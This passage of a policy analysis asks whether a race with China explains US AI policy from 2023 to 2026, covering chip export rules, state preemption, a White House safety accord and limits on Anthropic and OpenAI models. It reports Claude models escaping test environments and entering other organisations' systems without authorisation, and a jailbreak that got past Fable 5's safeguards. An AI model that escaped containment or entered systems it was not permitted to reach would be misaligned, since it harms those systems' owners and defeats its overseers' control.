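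Trump declined to settle the matter. Reporters asked him about the two departments as he left for Asia on 16 November, three days before a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and added, "They both are acceptable but they are different views." He had no plans to replace Lutnick, who travelled with him.

This remark deserves somewhat less weight because Trump was smoothing over a quarrel among his own officials just before a summit. It still fits poorly with the race reading. A president who wanted above all to beat China could have tolerated a dispute about how to do it, but Trump described a dispute about whether to get along with China at all, and he accepted both sides.

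Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. It listed six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open the next day, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

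### Late strategy or reaction to a shock

A long delay alone does not show that officials lacked a strategy. Biden's officials, who had a fairly consistent aim, took 27 months to write a rule about purchases through third countries. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend since 2022 towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". On that view, the 2023 limits stopped Chinese subsidiaries from freely buying chips, and the November rule extended those limits to renting them.

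There is also good evidence that officials had begun work on the rule before Huang resigned. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, and they are unlikely to have written it in four days. By the day of the resignation, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was finishing it. Nvidia seems to have expected trouble too. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was requiring its cloud partners to meet a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers.

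The scandal may explain the rule's date. About 79 weeks passed between BIS's announcement in May 2025 and the November rule. If officials would have published the rule whenever it was ready, and every week was equally likely, the chance of publication in the week after Huang's resignation would be 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent. If they were reacting to the scandal, the chance might be 50 per cent, which would make the timing about 40 times as likely. But if the rule was already due within the month, the chance without the scandal rises to 25 per cent, and the timing is only twice as likely under a reaction. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the strength of this evidence depends heavily on whether the rule was really close to completion. The meeting with Xi could also explain the date, since Trump had announced or threatened technology restrictions before earlier meetings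 with Chinese leaders.

If four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, as Bessent's complaint suggests, officials already knew about the risk before Huang resigned. That makes it hard to explain their reaction as that of a government in a race responding to a newly revealed leak. The scandal changed the politics much more than it changed what officials knew. It embarrassed the department that had been holding back and temporarily removed the company's most effective advocate of chip sales to China. Koren thought it had also called the argument for those sales into question.

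The best explanation is that part of the government had been pursuing the denial version for some time, and the scandal allowed that part to prevail. The content of the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the scandal probably explains much of its timing. This is closer to muddling through than to a national strategy, because for 18 months the president did not choose between the departments, and the outcome depended on which one could block the others.

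The rule does fit the race reading in one respect. It mainly burdens Chinese companies and the foreign data centres that serve them, while giving American cloud companies an advantage in the five named countries. Nvidia may lose sales, but no American developer loses access to chips. The effect on China will depend on how BIS handles licence applications. If it refuses most of the data centres that apply before 17 February, the rule will work much like a ban. If it approves them, Chinese companies will continue to rent chips that they are not allowed to buy.

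## Rules for AI companies at home, 2023 to 2026

Rules for American developers are a harder test of the race reading than the chip rule of November 2026, because under that reading Washington should remove whatever slows those developers down. Trump has tried to remove many such obstacles since January 2025, and has succeeded except where he needed Congress. Then, in September 2026, he signed an agreement in which six companies promised to do more safety work.

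### What Biden made developers report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 put duties on developers (Federal Register, 2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company that was developing a very powerful model or intended to.

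A company had to report its training plans, how it protected them from sophisticated attackers, and who held the model's weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Until the government published guidance on these tests, companies had to report only the ones they had chosen to run. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

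The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 1,000,000 seconds (about eleven and a half days) at full capacity, or in about a month at 40 per cent of capacity. It would need about 50,500 H200 chips, going by Nvidia's figures for 8-bit operations, so a company able to buy one could also afford the reporting.

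Biden also wanted American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their computers to train a model of this size that might help with hacking. That would have covered a Chinese developer that rented computers from an American company, but not one that trained on its own machines in China. Section 4.2 of the order does not mention China. The burden on American developers was small, so the order is only weak evidence against a race.

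### The revocation and the renamed institute

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so in an order called Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions. That order also cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on other subjects. Three days later Trump issued the order in which he asked for the Action Plan. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the order's policy statement. There is no mention of a rival in the statement, and the stated aim is dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

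A race for dominance would explain the revocation of Biden's order, but so would ordinary party politics. Trump was cancelling dozens of Biden's orders and would probably have cancelled this one even if China had no AI companies. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Some of Biden's approach later returned in the order on reviewing advanced models that Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service finds that this order contains tasks similar to those in Biden's, but it does not require licences.

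In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change did not free American developers from any requirement, because the old institute never had the power to make a company submit a model. A month later, the White House asked CAISI in the Action Plan to evaluate American frontier models as well as foreign ones. Wallsten, writing for the Technology Policy Institute, therefore goes too far in seeing the change as a judgment that testing frontier models before release is not the government's job.

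### The Senate leaves state laws in place

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and state legislatures had begun to write their own rules. In 2024, for example, Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decisions treat protected groups unfairly. Technology companies did not want to face 50 sets of rules and asked Congress for preemption, which is federal law that overrides state law.

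In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The House passed the bill on 22 May. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators had heard the argument about China many times. Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, had held a hearing in May called "Winning the AI Race". He championed the moratorium, then voted with almost all other senators to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians until Congress did.

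The Senate margin overstates how many senators rejected the argument about China, because the moratorium's supporters had little reason to vote for it once it was sure to lose. The House vote is also an unreliable measure of support for that argument, because members were voting on a whole budget. Still, Congress turned down a chance to spare American developers a burden in the name of beating China.

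State legislatures then added to the burden. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Chinese companies that do business in those states must comply too, but American developers have far more customers there and bear most of the cost. Federal officials did not write these laws, so the evidence of their aims is how hard they tried to stop them.

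### Trump tries without Congress

Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, but he did not name China. Only one of his three complaints about state laws was about speed. He said that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that states were forcing ideological bias into models, with Colorado as his example, and that some state laws reached beyond state borders, but neither objection depends on having a foreign rival.

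A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect pressure. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list would lose their share of federal broadband funds not meant for building networks. Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

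In the same order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The child-safety exemption met one of Blackburn's objections. This is much like the process of trial, complaint and revision that Lindblom described, but Trump kept the goal of preemption.

The White House sent Congress its four-page framework in March 2026. Besides preemption, the White House (2026) recommended that Congress create no new federal body to write AI rules and protect developers from liability when other people misuse their models. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July.

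Republicans had now tried to stop state regulation three times in ten months. This persistence is the best domestic evidence that a race for dominance drove policy, because officials who respond only to the latest pressure would probably have dropped preemption after losing 99 to 1. However, technology companies wanted preemption throughout, and their steady pressure could explain the persistence equally well.

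### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By autumn 2026, safety failures at AI companies had given Washington a reason to act. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

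Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, reportedly pitched the idea for the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before and then drafted the text, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The other company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

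The accord sets out four layers of control. First, a company needs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups.

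Compared with Biden's order, the accord asks for more checking but gives the government less information.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Companies covered | Any developer above the computing threshold | The six signatories |
| Outside auditor | Not part of the reporting duty | Each company hires one |
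| Who receives the results | The Commerce Department | A committee of the company's board |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to its text, Congress might later turn the steps into law. The companies already took some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

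The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would introduce the technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By then, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone had completed an audit.

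Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day he signed, Trump described AI as a contest between the United States and China with no "second place", and said he would never "stifle" its growth. But what he signed gave American developers new work that no Chinese company had to do. The promise about hacking closely follows the incidents of the previous months, as muddling through predicts.

A supporter of the race reading could answer that the accord required very little of the companies and may have headed off stricter rules. The White House meeting was meant to calm Americans' fears about AI, and some people in the industry were calling for a slowdown. A president who cared only about speed might well have chosen a voluntary accord as the least restrictive response. This reasonably explains why the accord is so light, but a president who simply disliked regulation would have made the same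 choice.

### Whether race talk drives deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has made the fullest case that talk of a race leads governments to drop safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to beat its rivals in AI. The belief rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows companies considerably, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

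Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so a country that gives up oversight for speed may keep its lead for only a few months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation. On security, Abiri warns that deregulation would make it easier for others to use AI for propaganda and biological weapons, and could eventually lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

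These arguments are mostly about whether deregulation is wise, and officials may act on assumptions that turn out to be false. Abiri's descriptive claim is that talk of an AI race has become a dominant way to justify deregulation and limits how much governments try to regulate. The American decisions allow a rough check of this claim.

| Decision | Who invoked China or a race | Did the argument prevail? |
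|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Nobody, in the reporting section | Not used |
| Revocation, January 2025 | Trump spoke of dominance three days later, without naming a rival | Trump needed nobody's agreement |
| AI Safety Institute renamed, June 2025 | The White House, in the Action Plan a month later | Partly; CAISI tests Chinese models and also American ones |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Supporters of the moratorium | No |
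| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Trump, who wrote of "adversaries" | In the White House, but the order could not repeal a state law |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Trump, in the order that asked for it | Not in Congress by July 2026 |
| Accord, September 2026 | Trump | Partly; the companies took on new duties, but voluntary ones |

People who want lighter rules keep invoking the race with China, as Abiri says, but the argument has persuaded few people who did not already want lighter rules. Trump could revoke Biden's order without anyone else's support, and he did. The moratorium needed votes, and its supporters lost even though they warned of defeat by China. Abiri presents the moratorium as the high point of this way of thinking, but its failure is stronger evidence that the argument has limited influence.

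By December 2026 the United States still had no binding federal safety law for frontier models. Abiri could reply that the main effect of race talk is to keep Congress from passing such laws, and fear of China may have discouraged members from proposing one. That is possible, but Congress also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, when no race was involved. Legislators often disagree too much to act, which would explain why Congress completed neither federal AI safety legislation nor federal preemption.

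Abiri thinks talk of an AI race persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, beating China is often a justification for deregulation rather than the reason for it, which also fits poorly with the view that a race for dominance explains AI policy.

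## Restricting America's own leading models in 2026

The US government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI before they signed the accord of September 2026. It shut Anthropic out of military work in March, and in June it limited who could use new models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. Trump also signed an order on reviewing frontier models before their release. The government did nothing comparable to Chinese developers. Under the race reading, officials would not slow American companies more than Chinese ones, so these decisions test that reading directly.

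### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

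On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting requirement, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

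Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an undersecretary. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted a say in operational decisions, been hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

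Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. It also said that it could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government's lawyers later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version of Claude.

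### Two courts, two laws

Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI. She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which officials would have been unlikely to do if they suspected the company of sabotage.

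The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the other procurement law, upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

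The designation therefore stands under one law but not the other. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But Lin blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

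Part of this fits the race reading. A government in a hurry to use AI in war would not want a supplier to decide which lawful uses to allow, and the US government had other suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that eight AI companies had agreed by May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also describes a memorandum in which Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could, without approval, disable or modify an AI system the military depends on.

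But the Pentagon could have achieved that by ending the contract, which Lin said it was free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll, for example, would not have given the military better AI. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government that put the race first would have had good reason not to impose such a loss on one of the country's strongest developers.

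### A review order, cancelled and then signed

In April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it. The White House began drafting an order under which the government would examine such models before release.

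Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June.

The final order gave the government 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, the earlier draft failed after companies complained of overregulation. The White House also added a clause about licensing and specified that the commerce secretary would act through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's technical standards agency.

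Accounts differ on whether the first draft made review mandatory. The Next Web says it did, while O'Brien says the review was described as a voluntary collaboration. Some people involved wanted a mandatory review. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, secured the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause on licensing.

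*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed as Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so the model could take longer than 30 days to reach the public. News reports described the 30 days as a period before public release.

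The licensing clause is also narrow. It provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises licensing. Agencies kept whatever powers they had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. Defense One overstates the clause when it says that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing.

The companies welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but feared that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

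Trump's cancellation is unusually good evidence for the race reading. He had a finished order and an audience of executives, and he cancelled the event for a reason specific to China. That reason also suited the companies that wanted lighter rules, and Sacks had intervened before Trump cancelled. Trump may have sincerely feared that America would lose its lead, but a president who only wanted to please the industry would have done and said much the same.

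### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June. The company built Fable 5 on another model, Mythos 5, and added safeguards to stop users from reaching that model's most dangerous hacking capabilities.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. The order suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure it complied, but its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive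 as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The letter did not detail the security concern, but officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It came from researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026), Amazon's chief executive told Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak, and Trump and his chief of staff joined White House meetings about it that Friday. Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

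Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, the company had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, British officials and private groups. None of them had found a general way to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

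Outside experts did not fully agree about the danger. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and said its methods could produce output useful for finding flaws and developing attacks. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the same research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said hardly anyone in cybersecurity thought the directive had a factual basis.

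The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner cites a report of this by the news site Semafor, which relied on one unnamed source. If the claim is true, the decision had more to do with China than the public argument about jailbreaks suggests.

After two weeks, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure, according to the AP (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, the version for the general public, was still offline.

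### OpenAI's approved customers

That same day, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 government-approved customers. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

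Officials worried that criminals or foreign spies would use GPT-5.6 to break into computer systems. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, and they wanted to be sure that OpenAI had adequate safeguards. OpenAI said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it had not reached the company's own danger threshold.

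The framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June was not ready, so OpenAI and the government improvised a procedure. OpenAI sent the government names of customers and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI described its participation as voluntary but did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default".

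The limits ended in early July, after further tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reports that the government had given OpenAI approval. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

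This was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models.

Some people saw the Fable 5 directive as another attempt to punish Anthropic. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with Trump's officials and still had to hold back a model of similar strength. Officials did treat the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order three days after its launch.

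### Do the limits protect the lead?

The four decisions differed in what prompted them and whom they affected.

| Decision | What prompted it | Who lost access | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | A refused contract term and a public quarrel | The Pentagon and its contractors | Still in force under one law in November |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The abilities of Mythos | Nobody; the review is voluntary | No end date |
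| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, 12 June | A reported jailbreak, and perhaps suspected Chinese access | All users | Two weeks for a few users of Mythos 5, longer for Fable 5 |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Abilities similar to those of Mythos | All but about 20 customers | About two weeks |

Barring foreigners from a powerful American model fits the denial version of the race reading, but the directive also covered Britain and every other ally. One possible defence is that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, since a Chinese hacking group would likely register under a false identity. But a group that could pass as British could probably pass as American too.

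The ban on foreign employees fits the denial version less well, because foreign researchers help build the models that are supposed to keep the United States ahead. In a social media post reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the directive made little sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of China. He added that many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably return to China.

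The limits on American customers do not fit the denial version. An American hospital that wanted to use GPT-5.6 to check its software in late June had to wait, just as a company in Shanghai did. American users of Fable 5 lost a model they already had, although the directive targeted only foreigners.

A supporter of the race reading could reply that a country protects its lead by securing its models against theft and misuse. Chinese companies had already used fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, and they could do the same with any model on public sale. Hackers could also turn a powerful model against American companies, including the ones that develop AI. On this view, better safeguards justify a two-week delay. Trump's June order similarly lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among its aims.

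This reply is strongest for GPT-5.6, because the delay was short, government experts used the time to test the model, and OpenAI could then sell it to everyone. But a government with no interest in a race would also want to keep hackers out of its hospitals and banks, so the decision is only weak evidence that a race for dominance explains the policy.

The reply is less convincing for Fable 5, because if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from China. Officials may have known more than they made public, particularly about the suspected Chinese access. Even so, the Commerce Department was reviewing licences to sell H200 chips to China in the same month that it barred British users from Fable 5. Ball pointed out this contradiction on the night of the directive. A government committed to denying China advanced AI would have started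 with the chips, because a Chinese company can use them to train many models.

On 30 June, the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor assessed in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) that the limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. The first danger looks smaller in hindsight, because the government lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 within days, but the danger to foreign sales is harder to dismiss. For example, a bank in Frankfurt that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have lost the model without warning on a Friday night, and a Chinese open-weight model running on the bank's own computers would have looked safer. The market version of the race reading depends on foreign customers trusting American technology, so the directive worked against that version too.

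### Abrupt decisions and small steps

Executive Order 14409 is incremental. The Congressional Research Service finds that it broadly continues the federal government's reliance on voluntary tests and partnerships with companies. The White House shortened the review, kept it voluntary and left the details to agencies.

The directive on Fable 5 is much harder to describe as a small step. On the morning of 12 June, an American company could sell a finished model without asking the government first, and by that night the government had forced one off the market. The Commerce Department did not amend any rule, so by the standard of whether officials kept the existing text, nothing changed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that officials were "repurposing existing legal authorities" to create a licensing system indirectly. The Pentagon similarly applied procurement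 laws about sabotage to a dispute over contract terms.

Decisions like these fit Pal's expectation that officials who know little and want to look decisive will often gamble. Lindblom's method does not predict them. The directive came on the same Friday as the White House meetings, before Anthropic had received any written evidence. The government's later actions were closer to Lindblom's method. It restored part of the access after two weeks of complaints, and it made a request to OpenAI instead of issuing an order.

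A government in a race would also have acted quickly on learning of a Chinese intrusion, but it would then have turned its emergency measure into a lasting rule. Instead, when BIS rewrote its export controls in November, it repealed the Diffusion Rule's controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

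## Talks with China on AI safety in 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed official talks on AI for the first time since May 2024, partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed the US government. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The details of what they agreed matter for the view that a race for dominance explains AI policy, because a government has an obvious reason not to promise restraint to a rival it wants to dominate.

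Under Biden, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts Washington sent and the political and foreign-policy officials Beijing sent. The two sides issued no joint statement and planned no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached by July 2026, and noted that the Geneva channel had not continued after the change of president.

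Biden and Xi gave up very little in Lima. Neither government had announced a plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, and the sentence they agreed on includes no way to verify compliance.

### Beijing in May

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", which include criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and said Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead.

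Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains Beijing's motive more specifically in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Lee writes that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. The two explanations are compatible, because Beijing would have had less to fear from Mythos if Chinese companies had already built something similar.

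Trump was less committed than Bessent. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, then added that "we want to have some guardrails".

The governments also gave different accounts of the result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers poultry, beef and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the two sides signed nothing on the subject.

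### The channel agreed in September

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue and said they took place under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials who mainly handled tariffs had therefore replaced the technical experts and diplomats who met in Geneva.

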